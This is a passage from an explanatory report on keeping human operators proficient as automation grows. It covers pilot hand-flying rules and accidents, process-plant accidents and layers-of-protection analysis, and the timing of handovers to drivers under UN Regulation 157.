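- recovery from stalls and from upsets, in which the aircraft is at a dangerous angle or speed
- recovery from a bounced landing

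Airlines had until 2019 to comply. US rules also require hand-flown exercises with an engine failure during takeoff and during an instrument approach.

Most of the FAA's other guidance on hand flying is advisory. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an FAA alert to airlines, reported that data from normal flights, incidents and accidents showed an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA reasoned that constant use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce hand-flying skill and could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when something goes wrong. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further, encouraging pilots to occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and possibly entire flights.

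In its 2017 alert, the FAA also advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It wants captains to decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. A quota could push a tired pilot to practise in poor conditions. But the 90-day rule is itself a quota, and if everything else is left to judgement, a pilot who never chooses to practise breaks no rule.

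The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular the agency still listed as active in late 2025, recommends that every pilot be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, whatever automation it has. It also recommends that airlines not insist on automation at all times and that they plan how pilots regain their skills after an absence. The circular is not legally binding, but it describes one acceptable way to meet training requirements that are.

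European regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, in June 2025. It encourages hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It notes that the FAA's circular suggests the possibility of extensive hand flying in normal operations. The bulletin asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise on commercial flights, to check recorded flight data for whether hand flying makes flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly. EASA did not think the problem serious enough for a mandatory directive.

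The two agencies disagree mainly about the fifth premise, that the gain from practice exceeds its cost and harm. Practice on a passenger flight is cheap and realistic, but it exposes passengers to the pilot's mistakes. Simulator practice avoids that danger but costs more, and pilots usually know that a failure is coming. EASA found that some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

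### Five skills within "manual flying"

Taking over from automation can require at least five skills, though regulators often write about manual flying as one. *Hand control* means keeping the aircraft at the right angle and speed with the stick and thrust levers. *Raw-instrument navigation* means working out the aircraft's position and route without a moving map or a flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer. *Energy management* means balancing height, speed and engine power so that the aircraft doesn't reach the runway too fast or get too slow on the way. *Failure diagnosis* means working out what has gone wrong, and *monitoring* means watching the aircraft, the automation and the other pilot closely enough to notice an error.

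| Skill | Binding US training rules | FAA advice | EASA bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Stalls, upsets, slow flight, bounced landings, engine failures | All three documents | Main subject |
| Raw-instrument navigation | Hand-flown departures and arrivals, not specifically on raw instruments | Practice without a flight director (2017); raw instruments named (2022) | Not named |
| Energy management | Airlines must teach it | Listed in 2017; a full chapter in 2022 | Not named |
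| Failure diagnosis | Unreliable airspeed | Faults that are hard to assess or have no checklist (2022) | Not named |
| Monitoring | Airlines must teach it | A full chapter in 2022 | Mentioned only as something automation leaves more time for |

Airlines and regulators protect hand control most specifically, although it was the skill that pilots in Casner's experiment had kept best. The FAA partly corrects this imbalance in its circular. It warns that many required exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's real ability. It also cites accident and incident reports in which manual-flying errors during unusual events came from weak cognitive skills.

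The circular therefore recommends longer and less predictable tests. An examiner who watches only the last few miles of a visual approach learns only whether the pilot can steer an aircraft that is already set up to land. If the pilot has to fly by hand from 20 miles out, without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control, the test also covers planning and energy management. If the test simulates runaway trim, in which the system that holds the nose at a set angle moves on its own, the pilot should have to diagnose the fault and land, instead of stopping once the aircraft is stable.

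A single accident can involve several of these skills. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the FAA, describes the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013. The crew misunderstood the automation, failed to notice that the aircraft was losing speed, and did not properly abandon the landing before it hit the ground short of the runway. Better monitoring could have prevented the emergency, though better hand control might also have helped at the end.

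Monitoring is also hard to test. The audit cites a 1994 safety study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. Yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors examined specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for the required spoken callouts. The 2013 rule required airlines to include monitoring in training but not to evaluate each pilot's performance. When the auditors recommended measures for doing so, the FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but refused to base training on metrics.

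Outside experts suggested some measures to the auditors, such as how often a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting. Measuring this would resemble the planted-error tests that Gan and Gan propose. Such measures are plausibly needed, because in one industry sample cited in the FAA's circular, pilots missed 44 per cent of the errors made in entering data or using automated systems. But that sample covered errors that led to deviations from the flight path, so it probably left out many that pilots caught early.

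### How little hand flying remains

In a sample of three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation group for the Americas. Three airlines can't represent the whole industry, and the advisory doesn't name them or say how much the time varied between flights.

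If pilots fly by hand for five minutes per landing, then at the landing rates in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, a short-haul pilot would get about 16 hours of practice a year and a long-haul pilot about two and a half. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, which leaves each pilot with fewer takeoffs and landings. The FAA has warned about this effect since 2013.

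The 2016 audit found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the number. At that rate, pilots would fly by hand for 12 minutes of a two-hour flight, more than twice the figure from the three airlines. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed their pilots' autopilot use, although aircraft routinely record it.

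Two of the nine audited airlines, which were chosen at random from 81, discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to avoid making a mistake while being graded. The sample is too small for a precise national estimate, but it shows that pilots can get almost no hand-flying practice even when their airline's policy permits it.

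Pilots' own reports of flying by hand are not enough to establish that they have kept their skills. The auditors point out that 80 per cent of the pilots in Gillen's study said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores still ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the licence standard was 4.

Flight recorders could measure hand flying much better, but they may also discourage it. Airlines use the recordings to find flights that strayed from the expected path, and a pilot who is practising will stray more often than an autopilot. This can give pilots who want a clean record a reason to let the skill fade. RASG-PA advises airlines to accept larger deviations from pilots who are practising and to dispel pilots' fear of being punished for flying by hand.

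The few minutes pilots still spend flying by hand may shrink further. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports that the FAA has proposed certification criteria for automating takeoff in a regional airliner, reportedly a first for commercial passenger jets. US rules generally bar pilots from using the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless the FAA has approved a lower height. A rule that requires a certain number of takeoffs preserves hand-flying skill only if pilots perform those takeoffs by hand.

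### What the safety record shows

Fatal accident rates have fallen with each more automated generation of jets, according to an Airbus analysis of accidents from 1958 to 2022 that RASG-PA cites. The first of Airbus's four generations had simple autopilots and cockpits full of dials, while the fourth has computers that interpret the pilot's inputs and normally keep the aircraft within its limits. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint US government and industry body, also said that automated flight systems have contributed significantly to aviation's safety record.

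Engines, collision warnings and air traffic control improved over the same decades that accident rates fell, and those gains could have masked any harm from weaker hand-flying skills. The fall in accident rates therefore can't rule out that the decline in hand-flying is very dangerous, as someone sceptical of practice might argue it does. All four generations of aircraft also had pilots on board who had learned to fly by hand, so the record is good evidence for adding automation to trained crews but can't show how safe the same aircraft would be if nobody on board had kept those skills.

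Air France flight 447 is the best-known case of pilots failing to take over safely from automation. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

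French investigators found that neither co-pilot on flight 447 had trained in hand flying at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. This supports the third premise, and the FAA's required exercise on unreliable airspeed addresses much the same weakness. More ordinary hand flying near airports might have helped much less, because the controls respond differently in thin air and the crew also failed to diagnose the problem. The crew had no time to relearn, either. In research cited by RASG-PA, pilots recovered up to 75 per cent of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice, but the crew had less than five minutes in all.

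Opponents can also find some support in the accident. The original fault was brief, and the aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the crew had held the usual nose angle and power. Crews of other A330s and A340s had lost airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. Some newer airliners can estimate their speed from other sensors, which protects against this particular fault without relying on pilots' memory.

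Accident reports rarely include the emergencies that crews prevented. Jon Holbrook, a NASA psychologist, illustrated the size of this gap with what he called a thought experiment. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, combined three figures:

- Airliners made about 244 million jet flights worldwide from 2007 to 2016, with 388 accidents.
- Investigators commonly attribute up to 80 per cent of accidents to human error, which would be about 310 of the 388.
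- Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, a figure he takes from the PARC/CAST group.

On these numbers, crews dealt with malfunctions on about 48.8 million flights that ended without an accident, or roughly 157,000 flights for every accident attributed to human error. If one in 157,000 of those flights would have had an accident without the crew's response, crews prevented as many accidents as their errors contributed to.

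Nobody knows whether the true share is higher or lower. Malfunctions that occur on one flight in five must mostly be minor. Many would have been harmless if the crew had done nothing, and an automatic system might have handled others. The three figures also come from different sources and may not describe the same flights. Holbrook's comparison shows why counting only accidents is unfair to pilots, but it can't show how many lives they save. It is even weaker evidence about hand flying, since a crew may deal with a faulty pump by following a checklist while the autopilot stays on.

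Holbrook's team also looked for useful actions in ordinary flight data. They analysed 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down. Some of the others seemed likely to end up too fast but did not. In one, the pilot traded height for speed early, which left room to slow down later by adding drag. No accident database would record this kind of energy management.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examines 14 accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, faulty sensor data led the flight computers to push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people before the crew landed safely. On United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, an engine failure destroyed all the hydraulic systems, and the crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft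 broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

Sarter and colleagues conclude that hidden software faults, unforeseen failures and floods of alarms will probably continue to require pilots. They chose the accidents they studied because the crews had succeeded, so the sample can't show how often crews succeed in general. The United crew had never practised steering with engine power alone, so their success is better evidence for having experienced, resourceful people on board than for any particular refresher exercise.

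### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed the next reduction in crew after the removal of the flight engineer. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise. In *single-pilot operations*, the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA began studying both ideas because technology was advancing, developers were building uncrewed aircraft, and the industry hoped to improve safety and efficiency.

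The industry's case for smaller crews is strongest for long flights. The autopilot already does nearly all the flying in cruise, and airlines often carry a third or fourth pilot so that the others can rest. If one pilot could safely watch the aircraft while the other slept, airlines would need fewer pilots on each flight, and the sleeping pilot could return if something went wrong.

EASA's researchers found that safety equivalent to the current system's "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with one pilot at the controls in today's cockpits, according to the report quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists risks that current technology could not adequately reduce. The lone pilot might fall ill, become drowsy or make a mistake that nobody else would catch.

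This finding doesn't prove that one pilot in cruise would be less safe. Accidents are now so rare that direct proof either way is impractical, and Sarter and colleagues call for more data on reduced crews. But EASA's researchers identified specific ways a lone pilot could fail, so the rarity of accidents is not the only obstacle to showing that single-pilot cruise is safe.

Unions oppose any reduction in cockpit crew. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argues that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* calls the proposals cost-cutting and argues that pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and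 take over if one is incapacitated. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the unions' safety argument overlaps heavily with the risks that EASA's researchers found.

Air France 447 complicates both positions. The emergency began in cruise while the captain was resting. He returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not work out what was happening in time, so a resting pilot may be a weak safeguard against a fast-moving failure. But two pilots were at the controls throughout, and the second did not save the aircraft either. A second pilot helps only if they can notice the other's error and are willing to correct it.

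Regulators have recently moved away from smaller crews. In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Later that year it paused its work on authorising single-pilot airliners, although AFM expected Airbus to continue its research (*European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, 2025). In September 2026, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The Citations' cockpits are much older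 designs than those manufacturers have in mind, so the decision is weak evidence about future airliners.

A smaller crew could give each pilot more practice. If four pilots share the takeoff and landing on a long flight, each performs one of them every second flight on average. With two pilots, each would perform one per flight on average. Each pilot might be more proficient, but during the cruise no second pilot would be awake to notice the first one's mistakes.

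## Operator competence in process plants after major accidents

Many refineries, chemical plants and reactors can shut themselves down when something fails, whereas an aircraft whose autopilot fails needs someone to fly it at once. Plant designers therefore have more freedom to choose what to leave to people. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Longford and Texas City influenced those choices, and each led to calls for both better-trained operators and less reliance on them.

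### How a plant divides the work

A tank in a process plant might receive oil and pass it to the next stage. A control system measures the level and adjusts a valve to keep it near a target. If the level climbs anyway, an alarm sounds, and an operator in the control room works out why and changes a setting or sends a colleague to close a valve by hand. If the level keeps rising, a separate shutdown system closes the inlet. The shutdown system should have its own sensor and valve, so that a single fault is less likely to disable both it and the control system.

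Reactors also shut down automatically. When measurements pass set limits, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. But radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so other automatic systems have to keep it covered with water.

Operators also start the plant and shut it down for maintenance. During start-up, levels and temperatures pass through ranges that the normal control settings don't suit, so operators do much of the work by hand. They get little practice at this if the plant runs for years without stopping.

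### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to a Three Mile Island reactor's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, and the reactor lost over a third of its cooling water in the first 100 minutes.

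Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators were watching the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and its level was high even though the reactor was losing water. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

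The operators had other evidence. Physics Today points out that the pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant, which should have told them that the reactor was losing coolant. They didn't realise their mistake for over four hours.

The Kemeny Commission accepted that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, but did not regard their error as the fundamental cause. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at reactors made by the plant's reactor supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, which neither told its customers nor stressed the problem in its training. After a similar incident at another plant in 1977, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed more precise instructions. Nobody acted on the warning, which came 13 months before the accident. An engineer at another utility asked the company how operators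 might respond to a rising pressuriser level and falling pressure, the combination that later misled the crew. The company took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to its customers.

The crew did what they had learned to do, so faded skill was not the main problem. More practice of the same kind could have made the mistake more likely. The third premise, that a practised person does better, therefore holds only when the practice fits the failure.

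After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, owners of US nuclear plants had to train crews on simulators and show operators the actual position of relief valves. The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that operators could protect the core before they knew what had broken.

After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators also asked for more automation. Containment isolation, which closes pipes and vents to keep radioactive material inside the reactor building, had not happened for nearly four hours because the plant's system responded only to high pressure in the building. Newer criteria, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had introduced in 1975, also listed rising radiation and the start of emergency cooling as triggers. Emergency cooling started within minutes, so a system that responded to it would have isolated the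 building hours earlier.

### Longford

The operators at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, had hours to act but didn't recognise the danger. On 25 September 1998, two pumps failed and stopped the flow of warm "lean oil", which the plant used to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas. After more than three hours without the oil, a heat exchanger was so cold that its steel had turned brittle, and it cracked when workers restarted the flow. The explosion and fire killed two people and seriously injured eight. Many people in Victoria had no gas for 19 days, and the disruption cost about A$1.3 billion, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

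Esso and the Royal Commission that investigated the accident disagreed about what the operators knew. The commission blamed deficient training directly for the operators' and supervisors' lack of knowledge (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 1999). It also found no current procedures for dealing with the problem. The control-room operator testified that in 17 years nobody had taught him the equipment's minimum safe temperatures (Spindler, 1999, *Gas commission highlights safety problems*). A former plant manager said operators knew that losing the lean oil was a hazard, but Clarke (2000) notes that the operators' statements and actions did not support this.

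Esso's parent company, Exxon, disagreed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* summarises a report to the commission that called the plant's procedures and training effective. According to the report, a detailed hazard study would most likely have identified the danger, and automatic protection against low temperatures might have prevented the accident. Industry practice did not require such protection when Esso built the plant in the 1960s. These findings are difficult to reconcile, because a company can hardly train people for a danger it has not identified at the plant.

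Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), which discusses the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's work, says that Exxon's experts had long known that extreme cold makes steel brittle. But Lloyd's Market Association's *Longford Gas Plant* (2025) says that Esso had moved its senior engineers from Longford to Melbourne several years earlier and had never carried out a formal hazard study it had planned for the plant. Exxon's side denied that staffing had contributed to the accident.

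The operators had years of experience, but they hadn't learned about this condition because it didn't arise in their daily work. They had three hours to respond, so they didn't need fast reactions or practised manual skill. Phoning an engineer who knew how cold affects steel might have been enough, provided someone in the control room knew that the cold was a reason to call.

After the Longford accident, Victoria required its most hazardous plants to show regulators that they had identified their major dangers and could control them. *Cold Embrittlement and Thermal Stress* (2007), a bulletin from the US chemical-safety organisation CCPS, used the accident to urge plant workers to learn the lowest safe temperature of their equipment as well as the highest.

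### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower. They pumped liquid in for over three hours with the outlet valve to storage closed, contrary to the start-up procedure. The level instrument gave a misleading reading, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

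BP's own investigation emphasised that its staff had not followed established procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, traced the causes further back in its *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (2007) reports that operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Investigators thought fatigue had contributed to the valve being left closed.

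After a merger in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered refineries to cut fixed spending by 25 per cent, and in late 2004 refinery executives set a goal of cutting another 25 per cent. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* says the cuts reduced the number of operators, the training budget and the training staff. The CSB found that the central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and that operators had no simulator for practising start-ups and emergencies.

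BP was right that draining the tower, as the procedure required, would have prevented the overflow. But the crew were tired after a month without a day off, had a false level reading and were doing a job they seldom practised. Training would have fixed only the lack of practice, and someone who can do a task well when rested may not manage it when that tired.

The CSB recommended simulators or similar tools for practising abnormal situations, and an extra control-room operator during start-ups. It also recommended several level indicators on each tower and automatic controls to prevent overfilling. These lessons did not spread throughout the company. After a fatal fire in 2022 at an Ohio refinery that BP has since given up, the CSB found that the site had not learned from Texas City or from its own overfilled vessel in 2019 (AIHA, 2024). The agency again called for both equipment and training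 measures, including better protection against overflows and training in how to stop unsafe work.

An automatic cut-off might have prevented the accidents at Texas City and Longford, where operators missed a danger. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system responded correctly, but operators overrode it and caused the damage. More automation would have helped there only if it had also limited what operators could override.

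### Shifts and simulators

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep a licence active. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 per cent of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a complete tour of the plant, and the plant must certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

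The shift rule mainly keeps operators familiar with normal operation. An operator could satisfy it for years without seeing a serious emergency. For emergencies, the NRC requires continuing training and an annual operating test, usually in a simulator. The simulator is normally a copy of the plant's own control room, linked to a computer model of the reactor. Instructors introduce faults, watch how the crew respond, and can stop and repeat the exercise. The US standard for these simulators dates from 2018, and the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed it in September 2024.

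Operators can learn the wrong lesson from a simulator if its model is wrong or incomplete. Before the accident, the Three Mile Island crew trained on a simulator that could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. A simulator would not have helped at Longford either if its designers had worked from a hazard list that left out brittle steel.

Rules for chemical plants are looser than those for nuclear reactors. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires refresher training at least every three years for people who operate hazardous chemical processes, but it doesn't set a minimum number of shifts. A chemical plant operator could therefore go much longer than a reactor operator without formal practice.

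The shift minimum for reactors was still in force in July 2026, but in September the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Separate 2026 rules for new reactors require a training, examination and proficiency programme based on a systematic analysis of the job. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, plants whose safety case relies on no operator action can use a simpler operator licence, but they must still keep their operators trained.

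### How much credit a person gets

Engineers use *layers-of-protection analysis* to check whether a hazard has enough safeguards. They estimate how often something starts the dangerous sequence, then multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed. They usually give an operator's response to an alarm a 1 in 10 chance of failure, as in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*. For automatic shutdowns, the chance ranges from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, depending on how engineers design and test them.

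Suppose the level control on the oil tank fails once every ten years, and the tank then overflows unless an operator or an automatic shutdown prevents it. A practised operator fails to prevent an overflow 1 time in 10, an unpractised operator half the time, and an automatic shutdown 1 time in 100. The 1 in 10 is the usual figure for an operator, and the other figures are invented.

| Safeguards | Chance that all of them fail | Average time between overflows |
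|---|---|---|
| None | Certain | 10 years |
| Unpractised operator | 1 in 2 | 20 years |
| Practised operator | 1 in 10 | 100 years |
| Automatic shutdown | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Automatic shutdown and unpractised operator | 1 in 200 | 2,000 years |
| Automatic shutdown and practised operator | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 years |

If an overflow costs $50 million, practice is worth $2 million a year without an automatic shutdown, but only $20,000 a year with one. The lower figure alone doesn't justify letting the skill go, because a shutdown usually protects against one kind of accident, while the same crew may be able to help with many. In a plant with 100 such hazards, all with automatic shutdowns, practice would again be worth $2 million a year if it helped equally with each.

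Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown share a sensor that fails 1 time in 200, the tank will overflow at least once every 2,000 years on average, however good the operator is. An alarm that shares a sensor with the level control should get no credit, because it may never sound if that sensor fails.

The 1 in 10 figure also has to cover the whole response. If the sensor, alarm and valve together fail 1 time in 25, the response will fail at least that often even with a perfect operator. Stress, complexity and poor communication can make the operator much more likely to fail. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) discusses these factors and compares ways for a plant to check the figure, including expert judgement based on how often operators practise troubleshooting. Some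 companies give operators no credit because human error is hard to measure.

A plant could use unannounced drills to test whether its operators' responses to an alarm fail less than 1 time in 10. It would need 29 successful responses in a row to be 95 per cent confident of this, which is feasible for one alarm but a great deal of work for a hundred. The drills would also have to include the distractions of a real emergency, such as dozens of other alarms.

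### The first minutes of an emergency

Whether a plant should rely on an operator's response also depends on how much time the operator has. Suppose a tank will overflow 30 minutes after the alarm, and the operator needs 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 10 to find the cause and 5 to close the valve. That leaves 12 minutes to spare. If oil enters four times as fast, the tank overflows after seven and a half minutes, before the operator has found the cause. Practice might shorten the diagnosis, but an automatic valve is much safer. Bainbridge likewise argued for automatic responses to very fast failures.

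In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified the need for a rule on how soon a safety analysis could rely on operators, and on which responses had to be automatic. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, existing reactors relied on operators in some emergencies. At some reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from its first water supply to water that had collected inside the building after a leak. The time they had depended on the size of the broken pipe.

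Later standards required designs to allow a minimum time before relying on operators, according to GlobalSpec. The time depends on the event and the country, and is commonly 30 minutes in Europe. If the first water supply lasts 40 minutes after a certain pipe breaks, a 30-minute rule lets designers rely on operators to switch to another supply only if the operators can finish in the last ten minutes. If a larger break would empty the first supply in 20 minutes, the switch has to be automatic.

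The current US standard is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), reaffirmed in October 2024. It sets out how to calculate time limits for manual actions, check that crews can meet them, and track them. Under NRC guidance (2016), a plant that modifies its control room may need a new review if the change affects what operators must do or how quickly they must do it.

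These rules limit what designers may assume, but operators may still act sooner. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency cooling within about five minutes. A plant designed to a 30-minute rule would not have needed their help in that time, but the rule would not have stopped them from interfering. Plants therefore also need procedures that specify when operators may reduce emergency cooling, and crews who understand why.

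### What operators still need to know

Plants have handed over the fastest responses to automatic protection while still expecting people to do much of the slower work.

| Task | Left to automatic protection | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Stopping the process if it passes a set limit | Following the sequence and comparing what goes in with what comes out |
| Planned shutdown | Stopping the process if it passes a set limit | Stopping equipment in a safe order |
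| Emergency shutdown | Acting within seconds | Starting it early if they see danger, and checking that it worked |
| Emergency cooling | Starting it and running it for the first minutes | Leaving it on until it is safe to reduce, and managing later steps |
| Diagnosis | Raising alarms | Finding the cause when readings conflict |
| Understanding the process | None | Recognising dangers that the alarms and procedures don't cover |

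Reactor operators rehearse most of these tasks in simulators. Understanding the process is the hardest skill to preserve with a rule, because an operator can work every required shift and pass every familiar exercise without it. To test for it, examiners would have to ask about situations the crew had not rehearsed, such as what happens to a vessel if its warm oil stops flowing for three hours.

Automatic protection can also increase the need for some manual skills. When a shutdown system stops the plant by mistake, people have to restart it. A plant with 50 such systems, each tripping falsely once in 25 years, would average two extra start-ups a year. These would give the crew more practice, but they would also expose the plant to more risk, since start-up is the kind of operation that went wrong at Texas City.

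## Handing control back to a driver

Designers of nuclear plants in Europe commonly allow 30 minutes before they rely on an operator to act, while a car that can no longer drive itself may give its driver ten seconds to take over. Cars are therefore a hard test of the second premise, that a person can notice a failure and act in time. BMW and Mercedes sold cars that let drivers look away from the road until the car signaled them to take over. By early 2026, both companies had decided to leave the feature out of their new models.

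### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes briefly at most | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the car |
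| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing while the car is driving |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

United Nations rules for driver assistance treat Level 2 systems as able to perform only part of the driving, even if they steer smoothly. The driver has to notice the system's mistakes without being prompted.

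At Level 3, or *conditional driving automation*, the car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and issue a *transition demand*, a request that the driver resume control within a set time. Drivers therefore mostly need to respond to these requests, whereas at Level 2 they have to decide for themselves when to step in.

### What happens in ten seconds

Suppose a driver is watching a film on the dashboard screen in motorway traffic when heavy rain starts to impair the car's sensors. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 systems on motorways and similar roads, sets out what must happen.

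1. The car detects the problem. For something it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must call the driver early enough that it could still stop before getting there. For unexpected rain, roadworks or missing lane markings, it must call as soon as it detects them.
2. It issues the transition demand and switches off the film, but keeps driving.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, it must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds.
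4. The driver looks up, works out what the surrounding traffic is doing and takes the wheel. If the driver has only taken hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it lets go, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.
5. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a stop. It normally may not begin this manoeuvre until 10 seconds after the demand, though a severe fault lets it start at once.

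The car ends in a stable, stopped state called a *minimal-risk condition*. While stopping, it should normally decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but not an emergency stop.

The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to a United Nations (2020) treaty record, and at first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. The table shows how far a car travels during an unanswered demand if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate.

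| Point in the handover | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Latest point for a more insistent warning (4 seconds) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Car begins to stop (10 seconds) | 167 m | 361 m |
| Car is stationary (14 or 19 seconds) | 201 m | 524 m |

Ten seconds is far too long when there is an obstacle in the road. A car travelling at 130 km/h would reach a lorry stopped 200 metres ahead in five and a half seconds. If the car brakes at once, it can stop in time with a firm but ordinary deceleration of about 3.3 metres per second squared. A driver who needs three seconds to respond has 92 metres left and must brake more than twice as hard. After four seconds, ordinary tyres could not stop the car in time.

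The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. It also lets the car delay handing over control until the danger has passed, which protects against a startled driver grabbing the wheel. Regulators have in effect accepted that the second premise is false in such emergencies.

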